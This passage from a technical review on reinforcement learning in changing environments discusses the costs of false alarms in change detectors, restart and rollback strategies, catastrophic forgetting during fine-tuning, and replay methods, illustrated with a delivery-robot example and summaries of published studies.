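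In the same paper, Gerogiannis and colleagues tested their restarting algorithm, which was built for abrupt changes, on gradual ones. The rewards drifted at random by a small amount at every step. They compared the algorithm with WeightUCB, which gives old data less weight instead of restarting, and which received the true amount of drift in each run. With the slowest drift, WeightUCB had 7.3 times as much regret as the restarting algorithm in one kind of bandit and 3.4 times as much in another. The gap shrank as the drift became faster, and WeightUCB eventually had less regret than the restarting algorithm in two of the three kinds of bandit.

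Gerogiannis and colleagues argue that slow drift looks stationary over any short period, so an algorithm for stationary environments learns well and restarts only when the small changes have added up. When the drift is fast, the algorithm's estimates go out of date before the detector has enough evidence to trigger a restart.

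## What adapting to a false alarm does to a policy

A detector's threshold determines how often it raises false alarms, but the harm from each one depends on how the system responds. The corridor robot loses a few points if it slows down for a few seconds, but if it retrains, it may replace a working policy with a worse one.

### Four causes of an alarm

| Cause | Example | Did the data change? | Suitable response |
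|---|---|---|---|
| No change at all | Chance fluctuation, or an error in the world model | No | Keep the policy |
| Real change, same best policy | Patterned carpet | Yes | Keep the choice of actions, and repair the encoder or world model if necessary |
| Passing anomaly | Rubber mat, for ten minutes | Yes, briefly | Slow down or stop, and wait |
| Faulty sensor or reward signal | Bump sensor that reports a collision on every left turn | Yes | Repair the sensor, and don't train on its readings |

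An alarm is false in the statistical sense only when nothing has changed. In the other cases, the detector has correctly detected a change in the data, so better control of its false-alarm rate would not prevent the alarm.

Detecting a change late loses no reward if the best policy stays the same. *Multiscale Non-stationary Stochastic Bandits* (2020) uses this fact in a proof about bandits, where detection delay adds no regret if the rewards shift too little to change which action is best.

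A faulty reward signal is more dangerous than a harmless change, because training on it appears to succeed. The fault deducts 50 points from the robot's recorded reward for each left turn, so the robot learns to avoid left turns. Its recorded return rises while its deliveries get slower. If the bump sensor fails silently instead, the recorded return never falls, and further training may remove the robot's caution around people. No check based on the recorded reward can catch either fault.

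### Restarts

An agent that restarts after a false alarm has to relearn what it already knew. By the earlier formula for restarts, three evenly spaced false alarms double its regret, just as three real changes would.

Proofs about such algorithms often bound regret without estimating the loss from a single false alarm, so an engineer can't use them to predict the effect of one unnecessary restart. In their bandit paper, Gerogiannis and colleagues assign any run with a false alarm or a late detection a crude bound proportional to the run's length, then show that such runs are improbable.

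The harm from a false alarm depends on how much the restart erases. In *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues (2025) examined an algorithm that restarts on a fixed schedule, whether or not anything has changed. Each restart sets every Q estimate to its theoretical maximum, so the agent tries even bad actions again until their estimates come down. They proposed a partial restart, which raises each learned value only by the most that the true optimal value could have changed.

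Suppose an episode has 20 steps with a reward of at most 1 each, and the agent has learned that an action at the first step is worth 6. A full restart sets the estimate to 20. If the true value can't have moved by more than 2, a partial restart sets it to 8, and the agent needs less experience to rule the action out again. However, a partial restart requires knowing how much the environment can change.

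### Fine-tuning with an emptied buffer

After a false alarm, the earlier data that Domberg and Schildbach keep out of the replay buffer are still correct, but the policy trains only on what the robot has done since the alarm. An hour later, the buffer might hold sixty quiet trips along the corridor and none through the side passage or past a group of people.

Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) came closest to testing this situation in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*. They trained agents on recorded data for a simulated kitchen task, then continued training on the same task using only new experience. There was no detector, but the task was unchanged and the old data were gone, as would be the case after a false alarm. With two of the three algorithms, success dropped to nearly 0% and did not recover. With the third, it dropped and recovered,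 but rose little, if at all, above its original level.

Zhou and colleagues traced the collapse to the critic, the network that estimates Q. It fitted the new data well, but its errors on the old data grew. The original training had also given low values to unfamiliar actions, a common precaution when an agent learns from recorded data. During fine-tuning, these low values spread to the actions the agent was now taking. Policies trained without this precaution don't have the second problem, so a fall to nearly zero may be unusually severe.

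*What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) reports a related instability in policies trained in simulation and fine-tuned on real robots. The experiments included more than 100 training runs on a robot arm, a four-legged robot and a model race car. When fine-tuning started without data from the original policy, performance dropped on the four-legged robot and the car, but not on the arm. These were not false alarms, because the real dynamics differed from the simulated ones.

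Part of their analysis still applies when the dynamics stay the same. New data change the mixture in the replay buffer, which can shift the values that the critic is converging to. Emptying the buffer is an extreme change of mixture. Until the critic catches up, it gives the policy wrong directions. For small errors, the resulting error in one policy update is at most

β · C · qᴹ · e,

where e is the critic's error, q (less than 1) is the share of that error left after one critic update, M is the number of critic updates per policy update, β is the policy's learning rate, and C measures how strongly the policy update depends on the critic. If q is 0.9, one critic update leaves 90% of the error and twenty leave 12%. With one critic update per policy update, training was unstable on all three robots and failed to improve the policies. With twenty, and a lower learning rate for the policy, it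 improved them on all three.

### A new context for an old floor

Alegre and colleagues' MBCD keeps a separate world model and policy for each context, so a false alarm does not overwrite the old ones. But MBCD may end up with two contexts for the same tiles and divide later experience between them. Estimation error is typically inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data, so two contexts with half the data each have errors about 41% larger than one context with all of it. Splitting the data four ways doubles the errors.

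The duplicate models make nearly the same predictions, so random differences in training may determine which is active. If workmen lay the thick carpet during the new context's warm-up, when MBCD does not test for changes, the new context is trained on a mixture of data from tiles and carpet, and MBCD may never detect the change.

### Resetting the detector

A detector that clears its records after an alarm, as DARLING from Gerogiannis and colleagues does, can lose the evidence it needs to detect the next change. In the earlier wheel-slip example, the test had 50 probes from before the change, enough to detect it.

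Now suppose a false alarm clears the history five probes before the change, and the wheels slip in none of those five. After 50 more probes with 30 slips, the statistic for a split at the change-point is only 4.2, below the threshold of 11.4. If the wheels keep slipping at the same rate, the statistic will never exceed 4.6, because five observations provide too little evidence about the old floor. The theorem for DARLING avoids this problem by assuming long enough gaps between changes and keeping false alarms improbable.

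A detector that measures a new baseline after adapting has a different weakness, which is that a false alarm can make it miss a later, real change. Suppose the robot's prediction residual normally averages 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.01, so a three-standard-deviation rule triggers an alarm at 0.05. Unnecessary retraining makes the robot drive erratically, and the residual rises to an average of 0.06 with a standard deviation of 0.03. A baseline measured during this period raises the alarm level to 0.15, so the detector misses the thick carpet if it later produces a residual of 0.10.

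In *When to Adapt* (2026), Antonazzi, Hernandez and colleagues saw similar failures in image segmentation, where a network assigns every pixel to a type of object. One detector they tested compared the network's uncertainty with a baseline taken after the last adaptation. It triggered a few times early on and then almost stopped, because a single peak in uncertainty could block later triggers. Over sequences of 16 environments, the network with this detector scored 38.4 out of 100 for accuracy, slightly below the 38.6 of a network that never adapted.

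Antonazzi and colleagues' own detector had a related problem with a new camera. One of its signals fires when the mismatch between images and network exceeds twice its baseline, the level recorded just after the last adaptation. The new camera's images matched poorly from the start, so the baseline was already high and the signal didn't fire until they lowered the factor to 1.5. A second baseline, recorded before release and never reset, would help engineers notice such cases and would also reveal slow wear that repeated resets had hidden.

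### Alarms that cause more alarms

Retraining changes how the robot drives, which can affect the signals its detector monitors. If retraining after a false alarm makes the policy slightly worse, the robot might cut corners and drive close to walls, where it has little experience. The world model then predicts badly and returns fall, which can trigger another alarm and more retraining.

As and colleagues describe most of this loop. An inaccurate critic distorts the policy, the distorted policy collects different data, and those data make the critic inaccurate again. In a simulated race car with only a mild mismatch in dynamics, the critic began to overestimate the value of many actions as driving deteriorated. Their system had no change detector, so the experiment shows how behaviour can drift but not how many alarms would follow.

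In a simple model, each adaptation triggers r further alarms on average. If r is less than 1, the expected total from one false alarm, counting itself, is 1/(1 − r) alarms, which is two if r is 0.5 and ten if r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the expected total is infinite. Canonaco and colleagues' correction for policy changes would reduce r for a detector based on returns, but it does not correct the residuals of a world model.

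### The missing control experiment

No published experiment appears to run a complete detect-and-adapt loop for a deep reinforcement-learning policy in an unchanged environment and report how much performance the policy loses. Domberg and Schildbach introduced a real change in every experiment, and the main tests of DARLING all contain changes. Zollicoffer and colleagues tested detectors in unchanged environments, but the agents did not train after an alarm. Canonaco and colleagues' detector raised no false alarms before the changes in their main tests, so there was no damage from false alarms to measure.

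Research on bandits comes closer. *Nearly Optimal Adaptive Procedure with Change Detection for Piecewise-Stationary Bandit* (2018) bounds the regret of a restarting algorithm when nothing changes, and *A Near-Optimal Change-Detection Based Algorithm for Piecewise-Stationary Combinatorial Semi-Bandits* (2019) includes a separate term for false alarms in a similar bound. Both results are upper limits for simple learners, not measurements. *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits* (2019) reports regret and restarts averaged over 1,000 runs, but the environment does change during those runs, so the figures combine useful and unnecessary restarts. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) observes that change-point methods still focus mainly on detection, which may explain why researchers have paid less attention to what happens after an alarm.

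The necessary control would place copies of one trained policy in the environment where it was trained, keep that environment fixed, and compare four groups:

1. The policy never changes.
2. The detector runs normally, and every alarm triggers adaptation.
3. The policy adapts at random times, whatever the detector's signal. Real false alarms may be too rare to study otherwise.
4. The policy adapts at the same random times but keeps its old replay buffer.

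The loss per false alarm is the total return an adapted policy loses relative to the fixed policy before the two perform equally well again. If they never do, the experiment should report the lasting loss per false alarm. Comparing the two groups that adapt at random times shows how much of the loss comes from emptying the buffer.

Measuring a small loss takes many trips. If returns have a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between two averages of 800 trips each has a standard error of 0.5, so a loss of one point per trip would be barely detectable. Each group also needs several separate training runs, because one run may go unusually well or badly. The experimenters should also introduce a real change in all groups and check whether detectors that have already raised a false alarm take longer to respond.

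### A threshold based on cost

The greater the loss per false alarm, the more cautious the detector should be. The following calculation is meant to illustrate this, not to recommend a setting. It assumes a CUSUM detector with correct models, which gives a false-alarm rate of about exp(−h) and a detection delay of about h/K, where h is the threshold and K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Let c be the loss per false alarm, λ the number of real changes per step, and g the loss per step of delay. The average loss per step is then

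c · exp(−h) + λgh/K.

Raising h reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is smallest where the slope, −c · exp(−h) + λg/K, equals zero, which gives

h = ln(cK / λg).

With K = 0.5, λ = 0.00001 and g = 1, the results are as follows.

| Loss per false alarm, c | Threshold, h | Average steps between false alarms | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 17.0 | 25 million | 34 |
| 5 | 12.4 | 250,000 | 25 |

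The corridor robot loses 500 points by making fifty unnecessary trips through the side passage, and 5 points by stopping for five seconds to check the floor. Making the penalty for a false alarm a hundred times smaller shortens the best delay by only about nine steps.

Underestimating c is much worse than overestimating it. Setting the threshold for c = 5 when c is really 500 makes the average loss about 6.2 times the minimum, while the opposite mistake makes it only 27% higher than the minimum. Since nobody has measured c for most systems, this favours a high threshold for any alarm that triggers retraining. If one false alarm tends to cause others, c should include the loss from those too. None of this corrects for errors in a learned model, which can make false alarms much more frequent than exp(−h).

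### Confirmation periods

A system can wait after an alarm and retrain only if the evidence persists. With a fifteen-minute wait, a rubber mat that cleaners remove after ten minutes would not trigger retraining. The patterned carpet or a broken bump sensor still would, since both persist.

How much waiting helps with real false alarms depends on what evidence the system collects in the meantime. If an unchanged floor fails a test 1% of the time, it fails two independent tests 0.01% of the time. But if a slight slope caused the first failure, it will probably cause the second as well. In that case, repeating the same test on the same signal helps little more than raising the threshold. A different test, such as driving at a set speed over tiles that an engineer has checked, is more informative.

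Waiting also means that the robot uses an unsuitable policy for longer after a real change. On the thick carpet, it loses ten points per trip as a result. After a brake failure, it could collide with something, so it should slow down while it waits for confirmation.

### Shadow copies and rollback

Another safeguard is to train a copy of the policy, called a shadow copy, while the old policy stays in control. If the alarm was false, the old policy loses no performance and its behaviour triggers no further alarms. The main drawback is the extra computing time.

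But the shadow copy learns only from the old policy's trips, so it may overestimate actions that the old policy never takes. It needs a supervised trial before it takes over. With a standard deviation of 10 points per trip, eight trips by each policy give reasonable evidence of a ten-point improvement, such as the gain from switching to the side passage. Ruling out a one-point loss would take about 800 trips each, so a short trial can find a clearly better policy but can't show that a new one is harmless.

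Zhou and colleagues' remedy for the collapse in the kitchen task uses part of this idea. They add a warm-up in which a frozen copy of the old policy collects the first 5,000 steps of new data before training begins. This prevented the collapse without any of the old data. As and colleagues found that the same kind of warm-up helped on the four-legged robot and the car, but training remained highly unstable unless they also slowed the policy updates. After an alarm, such a warm-up would also give the system time to confirm the change before altering the policy.

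Rollback means restoring the old policy if the new one turns out worse. In one of Domberg and Schildbach's simulated four-legged robots, the training measures never settled, and the system eventually abandoned the adaptation. Without rollback, stopping would leave such a robot with a half-trained policy. The saved version should include the critic, the replay buffer, the detector's baseline and the internal state of the training procedure. Careful restoration of that internal state is one of the conditions As and colleagues list for stable fine-tuning.

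The comparison has to take place in current conditions, because even the best route on the thick carpet earns less than the corridor did on tiles. A rule that restores the old policy whenever returns stay below their former level would therefore undo a correct switch to the side passage. Rollback also can't undo a collision that happened during the trial.

### Selective triggering

A system can also require evidence that adaptation is worth its cost. Nonaka and colleagues restart their agent only if

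n · r_C < r_L + (n − 1) · r_B,

where n is the number of equal periods left in the run, r_C is the reward in the current period, r_L the reward in the initial learning period, and r_B the best reward in any period so far. If r_L is 20, r_B is 100 and r_C has fallen to 90, a restart pays only if more than eight periods remain.

In their test on a simulated combination lock, this rule restarted the agent only after real changes. With this rule and partial restarts, the agent earned nearly twice as much reward as with scheduled full restarts. In a noisier environment, the rule could restart the agent far too often. Because r_B comes from the best period so far, r_C will usually be lower just by chance, and with 1,000 periods remaining, a shortfall of 0.1% is enough to trigger a restart.

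Antonazzi and colleagues combined three signals instead. Their segmentation network has a library of adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained for different surroundings, and it adapts by loading a suitable mixture of them. One signal responds to visual change, another to a mismatch between the images and the loaded adapters, and the third to new kinds of objects. The network adapts only when at least two of the three signals fire.

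On a recording from a university campus, the visual signal fired 42 times and the system adapted 12 times. Antonazzi and colleagues describe the other 30 signals (71%) as false positives during stable periods. In the main benchmark, they compared this method with adapting at every frame, at fixed intervals and not at all.

| Method | Accuracy | Adaptations per environment |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 38.6 | 0 |
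| Fixed intervals | 43.9 | 4.3 |
| Combined signals | 44.8 | 3.9 |
| Every frame | 46.2 | 518 |

Adapting at every frame gave the best accuracy, so unnecessary adaptations did little or no harm to the predictions. But each adaptation took about 0.55 seconds on the robot's computer at full power. For the campus recording, the total was 7 seconds for the selective method and 25 minutes for adapting at every frame.

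This result doesn't apply directly to retraining a policy. Loading adapters leaves the library intact, and the next adaptation can reverse a bad choice. Fine-tuning changes the policy's own weights, and a bad update also affects which data the robot collects next. The study supports selective triggering as a way to save computation, but it can't show how much performance the method would preserve in a robot that retrains.

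## How updating a policy erases earlier behaviour

When the corridor robot retrains on thick carpet, the update changes the same weights that let it drive on tiles. Its returns on the carpet can rise steadily while its driving on tiles gets worse, and nobody notices until it drives on tiles again. Researchers call this loss forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting when it is severe.

### Measuring forgetting

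To measure forgetting, engineers save the policy after each stage of training and test every saved version in every context. Let J_c(k) be the average return in context c of the version saved after stage k. The forgetting in c after stage n is

F_c(n) = max J_c(k) − J_c(n), with k running over the stages before n.

Suppose the robot trains first on tiles and then on thick carpet.

| Version saved after | Return on tiles | Return on thick carpet |
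|---|---|---|
| Training on tiles | −20 | −40 |
| Training on thick carpet | −30 | −30 |

The retrained robot takes the side passage even when the corridor is bare, so its score on tiles falls from −20 to −30 per trip, a loss of 10 points due to forgetting. The drop from −20 to −40 when workmen lay the carpet isn't forgetting, because the policy hasn't changed. Engineers can measure the 10-point loss only by testing the new policy on tiles, in a simulator or in a corridor that still has them.

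Taking the best earlier return slightly exaggerates the loss when measurements are noisy. If five earlier versions drive equally well and each measured average has a standard error of one point, the highest of the five averages will be about 1.2 points above the true value on average. The formula then gives a positive value for forgetting even if the policy has lost nothing. *The Effectiveness of World Models for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the return at the end of training in the context instead of the best one. By that measure, forgetting is 1,226 points for the CRLMaze agent whose score in the first lighting fell from 334 to −892. Many papers, including *Neuro-Inspired Fragmentation and Recall to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Curiosity* (2023), reverse the sign, average over the earlier tasks and call the result backward transfer, so forgetting appears as a negative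 number.

A network can also lose plasticity, the ability to keep learning from new data. This is a separate problem from forgetting. A robot that has lost plasticity might still drive perfectly on tiles but be unable to learn to drive on carpet.

Testing a policy only at the end of training can miss temporary forgetting. Suppose the robot's return on tiles falls from −20 to −45 midway through its training on carpet, then recovers to −22 by the end. The formula gives a forgetting of 2 if engineers test only the final version, although it was 25 at the lowest point. *Don't Forget the Critic* (2026) therefore reports both the change by the end of training and the change at the lowest point. The lowest point matters if the robot works while it trains, because someone might remove the carpet when the robot is at its worst on tiles.

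An updated policy should lose some of its earlier behaviour. If the carpet is permanent, the habit of taking the corridor is useless, and the 10 points of forgetting do no harm because the robot never makes that trip on tiles again. If the tiles return one day in ten and the robot makes 20 trips a day, it loses 200 points on each of those days. The formula gives 10 in both cases, so someone has to judge how likely the old context is to return. Lack of recent use is a poor guide, because a robot that has met no people in the corridor for a month still needs to know how to pass them.

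### Interference through shared weights

The simplest case of forgetting has a single weight, w. The loss is (w − 1)² in the old context and (w + 1)² in the new one. Training in the old context has set w to 1, where the old loss is 0 and the new loss is 4. Gradient descent on the new loss, with a learning rate of 0.1, then moves w towards −1 as follows.

| Updates | w | Old loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|
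| 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 2.56 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 10 | −0.79 | 3.19 | 0.05 |
| Limit | −1 | 4 | 0 |

No update was meant to affect the old loss, but it rises from 0 to 4 because the new loss contains no term for the old context. Most of the increase comes late. The first update lowers the new loss by 1.44 and raises the old loss by only 0.16, while all the updates after the third together lower the new loss by about 1 and raise the old loss by about 3.

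No value of w suits both contexts, and the best compromise, w = 0, leaves a loss of 1 in each. A network with more weights can often do better, but training on new data alone may not find that solution. Suppose the network receives the floor type as input and uses w = u on tiles and w = u + v on carpet. Setting u = 1 and v = −2 gives zero loss on both. But if training starts from u = 1 and v = 0 and uses only carpet data, each update changes u and v equally, because they have the same effect on carpet. Training ends at u = 0 and v = −1, which gives zero loss on carpet but a loss of 1 on tiles. The CRLMaze agents probably had a similar problem, since a network of the same kind handled all three mazes when trained on them together.

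### When the policy chooses its own data

A reinforcement-learning agent encounters only the states that its current policy reaches. In supervised learning, by contrast, the data set is fixed, so a network that gets worse at something is still trained on examples of it.

Suppose a robot must pass through ten doorways to reach a lift lobby, which it already knows how to cross. If it gets through each doorway 99% of the time, it reaches the lobby on 90% of trips. If an update lowers its success rate at each doorway to 80%, it reaches the lobby on only 11% of trips. It then collects about an eighth as much data in the lobby as before, so updates that teach it about doorways can keep changing its behaviour in the lobby with little lobby data to correct those changes.

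Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, gave the standard account of this effect. They divide the states of a task into "close" states, which the agent meets from the start, and "far" states, which it can reach only through the close ones. They describe two ways in which a trained policy can lose its skill in the far states:

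- In a state-coverage gap, the policy is good in the far states but has never learned the close ones. It loses the far skill while it learns the close one.
- In an imperfect-cloning gap, the policy is a slightly faulty copy of a good one and is decent everywhere. Its small errors add up, so it seldom gets to the far states, and its behaviour there decays while training corrects the errors nearby.

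Neither case requires any change in the environment during fine-tuning.

One simple example of a state-coverage gap is a one-dimensional task in which an agent walks right from its home to fetch an apple, then left to bring it back. It observes −c on the way out and c on the way home. Its probability of stepping right rises with the score w · o + b, where o is the observation. The agent starts fine-tuning with weights trained only on the way home, where the correct move is always left.

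If c is small, the observation is almost the same in both phases, and the policy has learned to go left mainly by adjusting b, which affects both. For c = 0.1, a gradient step that raises the score by 1.01 on the way out also raises it by 0.99 on the way home. Learning to fetch the apple therefore erases what the policy had learned about returning. For c = 3, a step that raises the score by 10 on the way out lowers it by 8 on the way home, which strengthens the old behaviour. In the experiments, forgetting was worse for small c. It was also worse when the apple was further away, because the agent took longer to reach the phase it had already learned.

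### NetHack, Montezuma's Revenge and a robot arm

Wołczyk and colleagues then looked for the two gaps in larger tasks, including NetHack, a dungeon game with new levels in every game. Their starting policy, a network of about 33 million weights, had learned to imitate AutoAscend, a rule-based program, from 115 billion recorded moves. It scored 5,218 on average but rarely left the first level, which is an imperfect-cloning gap. They fine-tuned it by reinforcement learning, with and without an extra loss term to preserve what it had learned.

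| Training | Average score | Average dungeon level |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 776 | 1.06 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 647 | 1.02 |
| Fine-tuning, with a penalty on changing important weights | 3,976 | 1.41 |
| Fine-tuning, with imitation of AutoAscend's games | 7,610 | 1.70 |
| Fine-tuning, with a penalty for departing from the old policy's choices | 10,588 | 2.66 |

Plain fine-tuning cut the original score by 88% and left the agent slightly worse than one trained from scratch. The best retention method doubled the score, setting a record for neural networks in this version of the game. However, Wołczyk and colleagues switched off a bonus for varied actions when they used retention methods, which may explain part of the difference.

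A low score could also mean that the agent still knew how to play the deeper levels but no longer reached them. To check, Wołczyk and colleagues had AutoAscend play up to a chosen level, saved 200 such games, and let the fine-tuned agents continue from there. The agent trained with plain fine-tuning did badly on level 4, so the skill itself had decayed. The agent also lost the ability to solve Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle inside the game. Solving it unlocks equipment that matters later but brings no immediate reward, so the agent did better in the short run by doing other things. Wołczyk and colleagues leave open how a training method could distinguish behaviour that is useful later from behaviour that should be dropped.

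Researchers studied the state-coverage gap in the video game Montezuma's Revenge. They trained an agent on the part of the game from Room 7 onwards, then fine-tuned it on the whole game from Room 1, testing it in Room 7 throughout fine-tuning. With plain fine-tuning, success in Room 7 fell considerably. It began to recover when the agent reached the room again after about 20 million steps, but never returned to its old level.

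In one experiment, a robot arm had to complete four stages in a fixed order: hammer in a nail, push an object, pull a peg out of a wall, and push an object around a wall. The starting policy had mastered the last two. After 100,000 steps of plain fine-tuning, its success rate on the final stage had fallen to zero, and over the whole run it learned no faster than a policy trained from scratch. When it was also trained to imitate the old policy's actions, the arm completed all four stages 80% of the time. The network had a separate output layer for each stage, so the interference must have come through the shared layers.

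When Wołczyk and colleagues put the familiar stages first, plain fine-tuning caused no forgetting, because the agent practised its old skills from the beginning. This control is strong evidence that the delay in reaching familiar stages causes the forgetting. The result held in simulation, with at least 20 runs per experiment.

### On-policy training and supervised fine-tuning

These agents were small by current standards. Since 2025, researchers have asked whether large pre-trained models forget in the same way, mostly by comparing two kinds of fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce answers it is given. In on-policy reinforcement learning, the current model produces its own answers, and training makes those with high rewards more likely.

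In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained language models on one task and tested them on others, including mathematics and safety. The table gives their results, in percentage points, for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. A negative loss means a slight improvement.

| Task trained | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss on other tasks | Reinforcement: gain | Reinforcement: loss on other tasks |
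|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

They attribute the difference to the source of the training data. A simpler reinforcement-learning algorithm caused almost as little forgetting, and removing the usual penalty for moving away from the original model had little effect in most tests. Supervised fine-tuning also caused much less forgetting when the model generated fresh answers at the start of each pass through the data and trained on the correct ones.

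In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) reached a similar result with three language tasks and one simulated robot task, in which they trained a policy to pick up a can and checked whether it could still open and close drawers. They attribute the result to on-policy training finding a solution near the original policy. Suppose the robot takes the corridor with probability 0.6 and enters the side passage by its left or right door with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1, and only the passage now counts as success. If training keeps the successful trips in their existing proportions, the new probabilities are 0.75 for the left door and 0.25 for the right. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of this policy from the old one is ln(1/0.4), or 0.92, the smallest possible for a policy that always succeeds. Supervised training on a demonstrator who always uses the right door solves the task equally well,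 but the divergence is ln(1/0.1), or 2.30.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that the divergence between the old and new models, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in the language models. The size of the weight changes explained at most 58% in the image experiment. A model given supervised training on the target answers closest to the original model forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning. So reinforcement learning's advantage comes from ending training close to the original model, and using on-policy data is one way to do that.

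The most encouraging result comes from robot policies. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) used on-policy reinforcement learning to train large vision-language-action models on one simulated task after another, with no protection for earlier tasks. Average forgetting on three benchmarks was 0.3, 1.0 and −2.4 percentage points. They credit the combination of a large pre-trained model, on-policy data and low-rank adaptation, which trains only a small set of added weights. Removing any one of the three increased forgetting significantly. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) reports severe forgetting when such models learn from a series of real demonstrations by plain supervised fine-tuning. It also argues that existing tests overestimate how well the models retain skills.

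### The case against natural resistance

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) dispute the idea that reinforcement learning naturally resists forgetting in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*. They point out that some of the evidence comes from data sets two to seven years older than the model, so its original training may have included them. They built a benchmark from five sets of image-and-text problems published in 2025, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. Standard reinforcement learning caused catastrophic forgetting on this benchmark. They deliberately chose tasks that the model did badly on at first, so training probably had to change it more than in the earlier studies.

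Their theoretical objection concerns where one measures the change in the policy. They prove that the loss of expected reward on an old task is at most

B · √(H · D / 2),

where B is the range of possible rewards, H is the number of steps in an answer, and D is the average divergence per step between the old and new policies, measured in situations that the old policy meets on the *old* task. With rewards between 0 and 1 and 200 steps, a divergence of 0.0001 limits the loss to 0.1. At 0.01 the limit is 1, so it guarantees nothing.

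Common training methods penalise divergence on the *new* task instead. In the experiments of Luo and colleagues, that penalty slowed learning and did not reduce forgetting. They argue that it can substitute for measuring divergence on the old task only when the two tasks are similar. For the corridor robot, limiting how much its driving changes in the side passage does not directly limit how much it changes on tiles in the corridor.

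This conflicts with the prediction rule from Shenfeld and colleagues, which also did not always hold in Chen and colleagues' experiments. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that divergence alone does not fully predict forgetting, although reinforcement learning was slower than supervised training and preserved more of the model's internal structure. Divergence on the new task looks like a useful warning sign, but engineers would still need to test the old task.

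### From language models to changed environments

In 2024, Wołczyk and colleagues found that plain fine-tuning erased old skills in both NetHack and Montezuma's Revenge, even with on-policy or nearly on-policy algorithms. Their agents lacked the other two ingredients in Hu and colleagues' analysis, a large model with broad prior training and a small set of added weights. A small controller for a delivery robot may lack them too.

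Many robots also learn from a replay buffer, which contains actions chosen by older versions of the policy, and Shenfeld and colleagues did not study such algorithms. The shape of the policy may also matter. In a simplified model, Chen and colleagues found that the advantage of on-policy training reversed when the policy could represent only one cluster of answers. When both methods learned the new target equally well, on-policy training lost 0.70 of the policy's overlap with its old behaviour, while supervised training lost 0.64. Robot controllers often choose each motor setting from a single bell curve, so they resemble this case more than language models do.

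Appearance changes can cause forgetting even when the best actions stay the same. Wołczyk and colleagues tested this with the robot arm, using a policy that could already perform two skills with normal observations. They added a constant to every observation in the first two stages, then returned to the same two skills with normal observations. A shift of 0.01 caused no forgetting and a shift of 0.1 caused some. With a shift of 1 or 10, the policy completely lost its ability to perform the skills with normal observations while it relearned them for the shifted ones. By analogy, a robot that retrains its whole policy in dim light could lose its ability to drive in bright light.

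The effect of a change's size on forgetting is still uncertain. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the relation between forgetting and task similarity as unquantified in reinforcement learning. Wołczyk and colleagues cite studies of simpler learners in which moderately similar tasks interfered most, so a smaller change won't necessarily cause less forgetting.

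A change in dynamics can require a different action without changing what the policy sees, a problem that the studies of large models largely leave out. Hu and colleagues give the policy a written instruction for each task, and a language model can usually tell from the question what kind of answer it needs. A robot may get no such cue when its motor changes. Suppose the left motor weakens, and the robot learns to steer slightly right to keep a straight line. After a technician replaces the motor, the corridor looks the same as before, but the robot steers into the wall. If the policy sees only the current camera image, no training method can make it drive straight with both the worn motor and the new one, because the same image requires two different actions. The one-weight example has the same conflict, and the robot can avoid it only with further input, such as a record of how it has just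 moved.

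## Methods that preserve earlier behaviour

Engineers can limit forgetting by adding old experience to the training data, penalising departures from the old policy, giving each context its own weights, or restricting the weights to values that provably preserve some old behaviour. A smaller step size also slows forgetting, but it slows learning too.

### Replay

With replay, the agent keeps experience from earlier contexts and trains on a mixture of old and new experience. In the one-weight example, an equal mixture leads to the best compromise, w = 0. In the two-weight network, it leads to u = 1 and v = −2, the solution that training on carpet alone did not reach.

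Kessler, Ostaszewski and colleagues tested replay on DreamerV2 in *The Effectiveness of World Models for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, which they presented in 2023. Their agent learns a series of tasks without being told when the task changes. It repeats three steps:

1. It trains the world model on episodes from the replay buffer, which keeps its contents when the task changes.
2. It freezes the world model and trains the policy on sequences that the model generates. These start from stored observations, so the policy also practises old tasks.
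3. It runs the policy in the current task and adds the new episodes to the buffer.

A buffer has limited space, so the agent needs a rule for what to keep. DreamerV2 normally discards the oldest episodes first. If the corridor robot's buffer holds 1,000 trips, 1,000 consecutive trips over thick carpet will replace every record of tiles.

Reservoir sampling gives every episode so far the same chance of being in a fixed-size buffer. Once the buffer holds n episodes, the agent stores the t-th episode with probability n/t, replacing a stored episode chosen uniformly at random. Each stored episode therefore survives this step with probability 1 − (n/t)(1/n) = (t − 1)/t. Since each earlier episode was in the buffer before the step with probability n/(t − 1), it is there afterwards with probability n/t, the same as the new episode. After 4,000 episodes on tiles and 1,000 on carpet, a buffer of 1,000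 episodes holds about 800 from tiles and 200 from carpet.

Only 20% of the training data then comes from the current floor, the carpet, which slows learning on it. Kessler and colleagues also tried drawing half of each training batch from recent experience and half from the whole buffer. In this example, that raises the carpet's share to 60%.

They also tested three other rules. One favours storing episodes that differ from those already in the buffer. Another trains more often on episodes with high reward, and a third on episodes where an ensemble of models disagreed. The agent measures this disagreement only when it stores the episode, so an episode can keep a high priority long after the world model has learned everything in it.

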